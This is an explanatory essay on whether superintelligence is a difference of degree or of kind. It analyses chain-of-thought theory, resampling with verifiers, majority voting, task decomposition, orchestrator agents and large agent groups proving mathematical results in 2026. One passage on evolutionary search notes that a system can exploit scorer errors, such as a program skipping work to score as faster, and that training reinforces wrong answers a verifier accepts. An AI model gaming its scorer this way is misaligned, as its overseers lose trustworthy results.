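The software question is whether some concepts are beyond us however much hardware we add. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies in *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper already do. If we lack something else, he thinks Rees's suggestion amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, which would be an appeal to the supernatural.

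That last step doesn't follow without another premise. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't grasp it, and an idea could likewise have a good explanation that some physical minds can hold and ours can't. To rule this out, Deutsch has to assume that there is only one threshold of universality, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees haven't. One reader pointed out that we are badly placed to test this assumption, because we couldn't think of an idea that is beyond human thought.

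Deutsch also reads the ape comparison differently from Bostrom. He guesses that somebody could transfer a human mind into an ape's brain by intricately changing its neurons. The gap between apes and humans would then be mostly in the program, and a mind that had crossed it would have no further gap of that kind to cross.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how this fits with the differences between people, noting that more than a fifth of American adults in one survey fell into the lowest level of literacy. Deutsch attributed nearly all such differences to knowledge and motivation. His example was an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might unknowingly treat children differently because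 of some trait that nobody has identified. That is possible, but it explains little without a candidate for the trait.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. All general-purpose computers can run the same programs in theory, but real ones have limited memory and some are far slower than others. Deutsch partly allows for this when he says that we couldn't solve some route-planning problems in the age of the universe. His argument is about what people could ever understand, and it has little bearing on how well a person could compete with a machine next year.

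### Whether the "super" is only better equipment

According to a more recent argument, researchers describe only a difference of degree. They speak of minds that would think thoughts we could never conceive, but the reasons they give are faster processing, more memory, instant sharing of knowledge and self-improvement. For example, nerve cells fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, while chips run at billions of cycles a second. On this view, these advantages are better equipment for the same kind of thinking, so "super-equipped intelligence" would be a more accurate name.

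The argument rests on a theory of intelligence as the ability to resolve conflicts and gaps, such as incompatible demands or missing information, under constraint. The theory has exactly eight modes of resolution, which come from four kinds of response (reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring and reorganising) and three kinds of constraint (on resources, information and structure). Once a mind does all eight as well as possible, more computing power can make it faster and broader but can't add a ninth mode, so a self-improving AI would approach a ceiling.

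Four responses and three constraints make twelve pairings, so the theory needs another reason for stopping at eight. But even a complete list wouldn't show that minds differ only slightly. Every English novel uses the same 26 letters, but we can't infer from that how much better one novel can be than another.

The critic who makes this argument concedes that the eight modes are only a model and could be wrong. But the critic can't conceive of a ninth mode, and argues that believers in a new kind of mind should have to describe one. We would expect people to be unable to conceive of a ninth mode whether or not one existed.

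The critic also proposes a test: if a machine's output couldn't in principle be explained to people, given enough time and background, it wouldn't be superior intelligence and might just be noise. For example, a mathematician whose proof nobody can follow has failed to communicate a proof. The test doesn't work for results that people can check without understanding them, such as a proof in Lean or a drug that cures people for reasons nobody can explain. It also sets no limit on "enough time", which could be very long.

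### A proof that takes 10,000 years to check

Suppose a machine writes a proof of 1.2 billion lines, each of them ordinary logic. A mathematician who checks one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 10,000 years to finish. She can check the proof in principle, but in a forty-year career she would get through only 0.4% of it. A mind with exactly her skills, running at Bostrom's million-fold speed, would finish in 20 hours.

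Ten thousand mathematicians could divide up the proof's lines and finish checking them in a year. If each misjudged only one line in a million, they would get about 1,200 lines wrong, and since a single bad line can ruin a proof, they would want a second team to check everything again. So the proof is out of reach for one person but feasible, though laborious, for DeepMind's imagined group of tens of thousands of experts. If it were a billion times longer, all eight billion people alive would need more than a thousand years to check it, even if they did nothing else. Whether a task is "unreachable in practice" therefore depends on the comparison class, as does whether a system is "superintelligent".

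None of the ten thousand mathematicians would have read more than a tiny part of the proof. They would know that the theorem was true, but nobody would know why.

Deutsch could answer that people would use a computer, and a proof checker would settle whether the theorem is true. But Erler and Müller describe a common distinction between enhancing a person and giving the person a tool. A calculator gives us the right answer without making us better at mathematics, because it does the work for us. Similarly, a proof checker would give the mathematician the result without improving her understanding.

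A reader of *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* accepts that with enough seamless additions to the brain itself, his future self could understand anything. He doubts that this future self could come back and explain it to him, any more than he could explain to himself in kindergarten what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols but would have no idea why. Patel also doubted that brains are so easy to expand. Nobody can do it yet, so a superintelligence might arrive long before people can upgrade their brains enough to keep up with it.

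### Grinding and insight

Some long calculations have short cuts, and the most useful meaning of "quality" is probably skill at finding them. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay about AI that is only modestly better than people, illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each. A fly sets off from one front wheel and flies back and forth between the two front wheels at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does it fly?

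One way to solve it is to add up the trips. The fly and the oncoming bicycle approach each other at 25 miles an hour, so the first trip is 20 × 15/25 = 12 miles. Meanwhile the cyclists cover 16 miles between them, which leaves a gap of 4 miles, a fifth of the original. Each trip is therefore a fifth as long as the one before:

12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 12 × 5/4 = 15 miles

A much quicker method is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly, travelling at 15 miles an hour, covers 15 miles. A third method uses only the ratio of the speeds. The cyclists close the gap at 20 miles an hour, so the fly covers 15/20 of the 20-mile gap.

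Brute force takes little work in this problem. Someone who didn't know how to sum the series could add up the trips one at a time and be within an inch of the answer after nine. In other problems, the number of steps grows too fast for brute force to work. If one method takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, a problem of size 400 takes about 10^120 steps, which no computer will ever perform. A method that takes 2^√n steps needs about a million for the same problem.

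Machines can also find better methods, which is different from running an old method on a faster computer. Genewein and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models guide a search through possible programs. It found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers).

A fast searcher can also reach an insight by trying many methods until it finds a short one. Genewein and colleagues warn that adding computing power alone to a brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Most of the gains come from better guesses about where to look. A million-fold speed-up therefore helps a mind much more if it already guesses well.

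The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly answered the fly puzzle at once. When the questioner said he must have heard the trick before, von Neumann asked "What trick?" and explained that he had summed the series. Anyone who saw only his answer and its speed would have credited him with insight. Most definitions of superintelligence are based only on results, so they don't distinguish a system that calculates very fast from one that has insight, though for many purposes that distinction isn't needed.

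Small differences in skill can also multiply. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long. If a large project has ten layers of planning and someone is 20% more efficient at each, they are about six times as efficient overall (1.2^10). A 20% advantage isn't a difference in kind, but a sixfold one could determine whether a company finishes the project at all.

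The essay also raises the possibility that people are already near the useful limit on open-ended work. Computers were vastly better than people at multiplication, clearly better at chess, though by a smaller margin, and worse at writing novels or large programs. That pattern looked more convincing when GPT-4 was new. Since then AI has handled programs as large as Bun, which suggests at least part of the weakness was temporary.

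### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list ways in which digital minds differ from biological ones, all of which widen as computers improve:

- They can take in and produce information very quickly, and today's models already read several books in seconds.
- Their internal processing gets faster with more computing power, or does more in parallel.
- Their working memory can be far larger than ours, and they can memorise much of the internet.
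- They can move from one computer to another, perhaps while running.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause or restore them at will.
- Copies can share experience directly, and identical copies can even pool the adjustments that training makes to their weights.

Most of this is better equipment, but the last two have no human counterpart at any speed. A surgeon who spends ten years learning an operation can teach it to others, but she can't copy her skill into them, and it is lost when she dies. If an AI learned the operation, a hospital could have a thousand equally skilled copies the same afternoon. Each copy might think much as a person does, so the difference wouldn't be in how any one of them reasons.

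The amount of computing available also matters. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, although they doubt anyone can be sure the growth will last.

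They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than now, would amount to superintelligence. This is reasonable under their definition, which depends on results, provided the systems work well together. Such a group wouldn't require a new mechanism, and people could understand any single step, but it would achieve many results that people in practice could not.

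### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

If AI models gain new abilities when they get bigger, a difference in degree has produced a difference in kind. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. Multi-digit arithmetic was one example. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. Under all-or-nothing marking, a model that gets most of a sum right scores the same as one that gets none of it right.

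Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model has the same chance of getting each one right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a researcher marks only finished answers, an ability seems to appear almost suddenly, even though marking each step would show steady improvement. Similarly, in the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, a small gain in capability can take a model from nearly 0% to nearly 100% on a benchmark with a steep curve.

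Recent writers still disagree about how much this explains. Chae treats abrupt emergence in large models as a fact whose cause is unsettled, and offers a theory of it. Genewein and colleagues say only that at least some of the apparent jumps may be artefacts of the scoring, citing the two earlier papers and a 2025 paper by Berti and colleagues.

Schaeffer and colleagues' point counts against a sudden new mechanism inside the model. It matters much less to someone who needs the whole task done, because a proof with one wrong step in 20 is invalid. The critic who prefers "super-equipped intelligence" similarly notes that water turning to steam brings new behaviour but no new physics. That is true, but a steam engine can't run on cold water, so the new behaviour still matters in practice.

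How a model is scored affects predictions about the next one. As the success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, the model in the table still fails at least seven tasks in eight, so a tester who records only finished tasks could easily conclude that it is nowhere near useful. A tester who also marks the steps would see that the failure rate per step had halved, and that halving it again would let the model finish about a third of its tasks.

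## How many language-model calls are combined into one system

How often a system fails a 20-step task also depends on how its scaffold arranges the calls. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such tasks with one try at each step. If something can check each step and the same model gets up to three tries, its chance of getting each step right rises to 99.2%, and it finishes about 85% of the tasks.

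We can write a call as a function from text to text:

y = f(x, r)

Here x is the input text, y is the output text, and r is the random draws that pick each token. A scaffold can run calls in series, with each output becoming part of the next input, or in parallel, sending the same x many times with a different r each time. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents, also lists parallel agents that exchange intermediate results while they work. Large systems usually combine all three methods.

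### Longer reasoning in sequence

The simplest way to use more computing on a question is to let the model write out its working. At each step, the model reads the question and all the working so far, then adds a little more. If asked for 47 × 86, the model could answer immediately, or it could write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. Researchers call this working a chain of thought.

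There is a mathematical reason to expect this to help. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. A longer question doesn't add layers, so the network can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far writing out intermediate steps removes this limit.

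Earlier research had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC⁰. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps and deciding whether one-way streets lead from one place to another are probably not. An ordinary computer can solve both in polynomial time, which puts them in a class called P. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but computer scientists generally expect it to be.

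| Steps of working for an input of length n | Steps if n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| About n | About 1,000 | Problems such as tracking the cups, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof turns a transformer into a slow general-purpose computer. Merrill and Sabharwal describe weights that make each new token record one step of a Turing machine, including the symbol it wrote on its tape, the direction it moved and the state it entered. The transformer has no tape, so it adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's position. It then finds the last time the machine was there and retrieves the symbol it wrote. A thousand steps of the machine take a thousand tokens, plus a few for the answer. Conversely, an ordinary computer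 can calculate each token in polynomial time, so a transformer that generates a polynomial number of tokens can't solve any problem outside P.

Running calls in series extends what the system can compute, because a scaffold can split a long chain of thought into pieces and pass the text from one call to the next. Adding calls in parallel leaves the system about as limited as before, since a majority vote over many instant answers adds roughly one layer to the circuit.

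The theorem shows what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, but it doesn't show that training would find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point themselves, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, call relating such results to trained models a central challenge. The construction also needs an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that lets a model use earlier parts of the text), a slightly unusual design and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. It assumes that the model never draws a wrong token at random and never fills its context window. Even a polynomial number of steps can be too many to run in practice, since n¹⁰ is 10³⁰ when n is 1,000. So the theorem refutes the argument that a machine that only predicts the next token can't, in principle, carry out long reasoning, but it isn't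 evidence that any particular model reasons well.

Real models make mistakes, and a longer chain gives them more chances to. If every step succeeds independently with probability p and nothing corrects an error, all t steps succeed with probability p^t. The number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time is then:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

The formula gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue that a gain in accuracy too small to notice on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

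They also found that earlier errors make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked for a running total as more words came in. When they planted wrong totals in the earlier text, the models made more mistakes later. Using a larger model didn't fix this, but models trained to reason before answering were largely unaffected. For models without that training, a fresh call given only the correct current total may therefore do better than one given the whole history.

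### Repeated attempts and verifiers

A scaffold can also send the same question n times and collect n separate answers. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, distinguish coverage, which is whether at least one of the answers is right, from the ability to pick it out. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

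If each of 300 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the probability that they all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so coverage, the probability that at least one succeeds, is about 95%. This is very useful to someone who can try all 300 codes on a safe, because the safe opens only for the right one, but it doesn't help someone who has to write down a single code without trying it.

The safe is a perfect verifier, and most verifiers are worse. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success when a system picks at random among the answers its verifier accepts:

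success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted answers that are right, and no number of attempts can raise the success rate above it. The table assumes that each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and that the verifier accepts every right answer.

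| Share of wrong answers the verifier accepts | Success after 300 attempts | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 17% |

When wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones, a verifier that accepts every right answer and rejects 99% of wrong ones still leaves about half the accepted answers wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that such false acceptances limit accuracy whatever the computing budget. In their tests on programming problems, this meant that no amount of resampling would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

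How often a verifier accepts wrong answers depends on the subject. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof. A program's test suite checks only the cases someone thought to include. For an essay or a business plan, the verifier is often another language model, which may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. Iyengar reports that about a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems got past at least six of eight judge models.

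The coverage formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. Two calls with the same question use separate random draws but the same weights, so if one fails on a problem, the other often will too. In the extreme case, a model that is right 1% of the time on average might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest. Its coverage would still be 1% after 300 attempts.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, is somewhere in between. Its average success rate on one set of maths problems was 27%, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Iyengar calculates 61% from its success rates on the individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general pattern. On any one problem, the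 chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Progress across a whole set can be much slower, because the problems still unsolved are increasingly ones the model hardly ever solves. Adding a different model helps if it is better at those problems.

### Majority voting

Without a verifier, a scaffold can still send the same question to one or more models many times and return the most common answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls a vote among samples from one model "self-consistency", which is the standard name, and a vote among different models "cross-model consensus".

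The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. His jury theorem, which *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves, concerns voters who choose between two options. If they vote independently and each is right with the same probability p above one half, a larger group is right more often, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For 101 voters, the chance of a right majority is:

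P = Σ_{k=51}^{101} C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 101 voters are right. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, which is much worse than a single voter.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with more than two options, a vote among samples of one model approaches the model's most frequent answer as the number of samples grows. For example, if a model answers a question correctly only 30% of the time but gives no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time, a large enough vote will be correct nearly every time.

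Voting fails when a question has many valid answers. Suppose a model gives a valid answer 60% of the time, split evenly among ten possibilities, and the same wrong answer the other 40%. Each valid answer then gets only 6% of the votes, so the wrong one wins. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) contrasts this with a verifier, which needs only one valid answer among the attempts. In this example, five attempts would include a valid answer 99% of the time.

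Correlated errors reduce Condorcet's 98% even more. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of its questions and 40% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. Five votes raise its overall accuracy to 63%. With 101 votes, it gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so its accuracy falls to 51%, below the 60% of a single call. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this rise and fall in real tests and traced it to the mix of easy and hard questions.

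The share of right votes also varies much more when errors are correlated. For 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the standard deviation of that share is about 5 percentage points, so it rarely falls below half. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance when any two voters' results have correlation ρ:

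variance = (p × (1 − p) / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.39, the standard deviation is about 31 points, and it stays near there however many voters join.

That value of ρ comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested whether using different models solves the problem. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes they were worth:

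effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Because the correlation between their errors is 0.39, adding more similar models could raise that number to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Nine independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was right 72% of the time, almost exactly the score of its best member.

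When the models are wrong, they also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice questions, the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Getting the same answer from fifteen chatbots is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it seems.

### Splitting a task into steps

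A scaffold can divide a task among several calls instead of repeating the whole task. Each call gets one small piece and the information needed for it, then returns a partial result that the scaffold passes on or combines with the others. Programmers also split work this way, partly because small pieces are easier to check.

The checking is essential when the task is long. In a chain of 10,000 steps with a 0.1% chance of error in each, the chance of getting through without an error is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Now suppose three independent calls vote on every step. A step goes wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong:

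error per step = 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

The chance of finishing all 10,000 steps rises to about 97%, for three times as many calls.

Voting works much less well if the copies' errors are even slightly correlated. Suppose one step in 10,000 is so confusing that every copy of the model gets it wrong, while the rest of the 0.1% error rate comes from independent errors. On average, a tenth of the errors are then shared, and the chance of success drops from 97% to about 36%. Using 300 votes per step would hardly help.

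In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system on this principle. They applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. Each call received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

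The scaffold kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins is:

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At a 0.1% error rate, choosing a move once it leads by three votes gives the wrong move about once in a billion steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task doesn't need many more votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system completed the puzzle without error.

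The scaffold also tried to reduce correlated errors. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the reasoning behind them had often gone wrong. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

The method works only if someone can find a good way to split the task. The researchers gave the model a strategy that solves the puzzle, and a short ordinary program could have made the same moves. Designing a new drug or writing a novel doesn't come with a list of steps. A bad split can also hide how the parts depend on each other, as when two engineers each design half a bridge well but assume different heights for the road.

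### Critique, revision and evolutionary search

In critique and revision, one call writes a draft, another takes in the draft and returns a list of faults, and a third takes in both and returns a new draft. A simple model shows when this helps. Suppose each round corrects a share g of the wrong drafts and spoils a share b of the right ones:

new share right = old share × (1 − b) + (1 − old share) × g

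If 60% of first drafts are right, and each round of criticism and revision corrects half of the wrong drafts and spoils a tenth of the right ones, the share that are right rises to 74% after one round and 80% after two. It can never pass g / (g + b), where g is the fraction of wrong drafts corrected per round and b is the fraction of right drafts spoiled. Here that limit is 83%. If the critic wrongly flags so many right drafts that each round spoils 40% of them, the share falls to 56% after one round and stays at about that level.

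Copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults, which lowers g. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a search for a proof in which several agents wrote attempts and models from different companies reviewed them. Over twelve rounds of review, a reviewer based on Google's Gemini approved three attempts that one based on OpenAI's GPT rejected. With the Gemini reviewer alone, the system would have announced three times that it had solved an open problem. Reviews of rejected attempts also produced about a quarter of the lemmas the system collected, which are smaller results useful in a larger proof.

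Evolutionary search adds a score and a memory. Each call takes one or more of the best programs so far and returns a changed version. The scaffold runs the new program, scores it and keeps it for later calls if it scores well enough. AlphaEvolve works this way. Genewein and colleagues cite it and a similar system, FunSearch, as evidence that such a search can find solutions beyond what was in the model's training data.

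Keeping partial progress can greatly reduce the number of calls needed. Suppose a good program needs ten separate improvements, and a call has a 1% chance of making any particular one. A single call would make all ten with probability 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If the scaffold can detect and keep each improvement, making them one after another takes about 100 calls each, or 1,000 in total.

This calculation assumes that every improvement raises the score. If the first nine make no measurable difference until the tenth is in place, the search has nothing to guide it. The search can also exploit errors in the scorer. A program scored only on speed may get faster by skipping part of the work, and the scaffold will then carry that shortcut into every later version. Copies of one model also tend to suggest similar changes, so the search can get stuck on variations of one idea.

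### A lead agent directing others

Some systems have a lead agent, often called an orchestrator, which is a model that decides which calls to make. In the arrangements so far, a programmer decides this in advance. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an orchestrator system as one where the orchestrator plans the task, creates other agents during the work, coordinates them and combines their results. For each new agent, the orchestrator specifies a role, a model, tools and instructions. Its input is the goal followed by the other agents' reports, and its output is more instructions or a final answer.

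A lead agent can work out for itself a sensible way to organize other agents. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes one that directed agents in translating a physics theory into computer-checkable proofs. It had three to five agents work at a time, each on separate files, because two agents editing the same file produce conflicts that are hard to fix. It also had some agents scout ahead before others attempted a proof, and it alternated between reviewing and repairing. The researchers hadn't suggested any of these methods.

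The lead agent is also a single point of failure. In the earlier example of a company whose program keeps failing, the lead agent split the question into 15 lines of inquiry. If the real cause is outside all 15, the other agents will probably miss it, even with 2,100 careful calls. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that systems limit the spread of errors better when something checks the agents' work than when the agents work alone.

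Communication becomes a problem as the number of agents grows. If each of n agents reads a message from every other agent, they read n × (n − 1) messages per round, which is 870 for 30 agents and about 100 million for 10,000. Reporting to one lead agent takes only one message per agent, but 10,000 reports of 500 tokens each total five million tokens, far too many for a million-token context window. With 100 middle managers each summarising 100 reports for the lead, no agent needs to read more than 50,000 tokens at once. Human organisations have layers of management for much the same reason, but each layer adds another chance that a summary will omit something important.

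According to *Avalon-M1*, about ten thousand agents ran at once in the group that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and they could message others in the group. This is one of the largest systems anyone has described, but human researchers still helped direct the work. They chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and used Codex to carry insights from one group to another.

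Messages also make agents less independent. If one agent finds a useful lemma, the others can build on it. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that teams that communicate keep improving for longer than agents working separately. But if the lemma is false, they may all make the same mistake, so a vote taken after a long discussion is weaker evidence than the same vote taken before it.

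### Training a model to do the combining

Developers used to build most of these arrangements by hand, but they now use reinforcement learning to train models to do much of the work themselves. Typically, a model attempts a problem many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. After enough problems, the model writes long chains of thought in which it tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again. One call can then contain a draft, a critique and a revision, which once took three calls and a scaffold. Training also reinforces any wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

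Developers can train delegation in the same way. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained the lead agent of its Kimi K2.5 model to create up to 100 other agents, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). The reward was roughly:

reward = performance + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finishing

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms count. Moonshot reduced both during training, so the lead agent was rewarded early on for dividing up the work at all, and later mostly for good results. Moonshot kept the other agents frozen at first, then trained them jointly with the lead agent. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes a system that trains only the lead agent and treats the agents it directs as part of its surroundings, much as a chess program treats its opponent.

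It is hard to say where one model ends and a combination of calls begins. A model can draft, check and revise within a single call, and a scaffold can do the same work with three. A lead agent that sends work to copies of itself makes hundreds of calls, but it learned during training when to make them, so the plan for combining them is partly in its weights. The claim that superintelligence is many clever calls combined would be true of the lead agent's system and arguably false of the single call, although the same model could do the same job either way.

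A single chain of thought can use everything written so far, but it must proceed one token at a time and fit in one context window. Separate calls can run at the same time and start without inheriting one another's mistakes, but each gets only what the scaffold or lead agent passes to it. Genewein and colleagues say that the gains from today's groups of agents often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation. They consider it an open question how much copies of one model can gain from working as a group when only their instructions differ.

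## What systems of many calls have achieved, and where more calls stop helping

The best evidence of what large groups of agents can do now comes from mathematics. In the second half of 2026, AI companies proved several famous conjectures and rewrote some very long human proofs so that a computer could check every step. Some of this work used ten thousand agents, and some used one mathematician and a model. A computer has checked every proof in the table.

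| Result | Who did the work | Time | Where the main ideas came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down | About 10,000 agents | 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise the proof | The agents, building on a result by nearly 100 of them |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | Dozens of agents | 11 days | Human mathematicians |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 agents | 28.7 hours | Human mathematicians, with lemmas from the first run |
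| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens of agents | 24 days | Human mathematicians |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | A model at each of two companies | Both found the proof on 16 October | The models |
| Riemann hypothesis | One mathematician and Claude | About six weeks | Both |

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company set several groups of agents to work on the problem on 1 September, and that one group found an example in which a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, shrinks and stretches, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found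 the proof, then translated it into Lean.

The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents shared the work evenly, each would have written 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about one message every 20 minutes. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the text was probably intermediate work that no other agent received. One agent writing at the same speed would have needed about a hundred years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

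A much smaller group of nearly 100 agents made an important early advance. After about 50 hours of work on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, they showed that the equations can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of their problems, moved agents to it, and put the Euler result in those agents' prompts. The winning group was also among those that received other groups' insights through Codex. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems about right.

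It is hard to tell how much the ten thousand agents contributed as a group, and perhaps a hundred would have found the same vortex in a month. OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run and doesn't report a comparison with fewer agents or an older model.

Some of the credit may also belong to people outside the company. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had settled the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see that work before its release. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The two companies' proofs differ significantly. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger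 Navier–Stokes result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

### Rewriting proofs that people already had

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, including the steps a human author would skip. The difficulty is mostly scale. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, its agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, but they had to prove 30,300 smaller theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally told them which part to do next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the statement of the goal.

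The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation. Formalisation is still a useful test of the composition claim, because thousands of pieces of work must fit together exactly.

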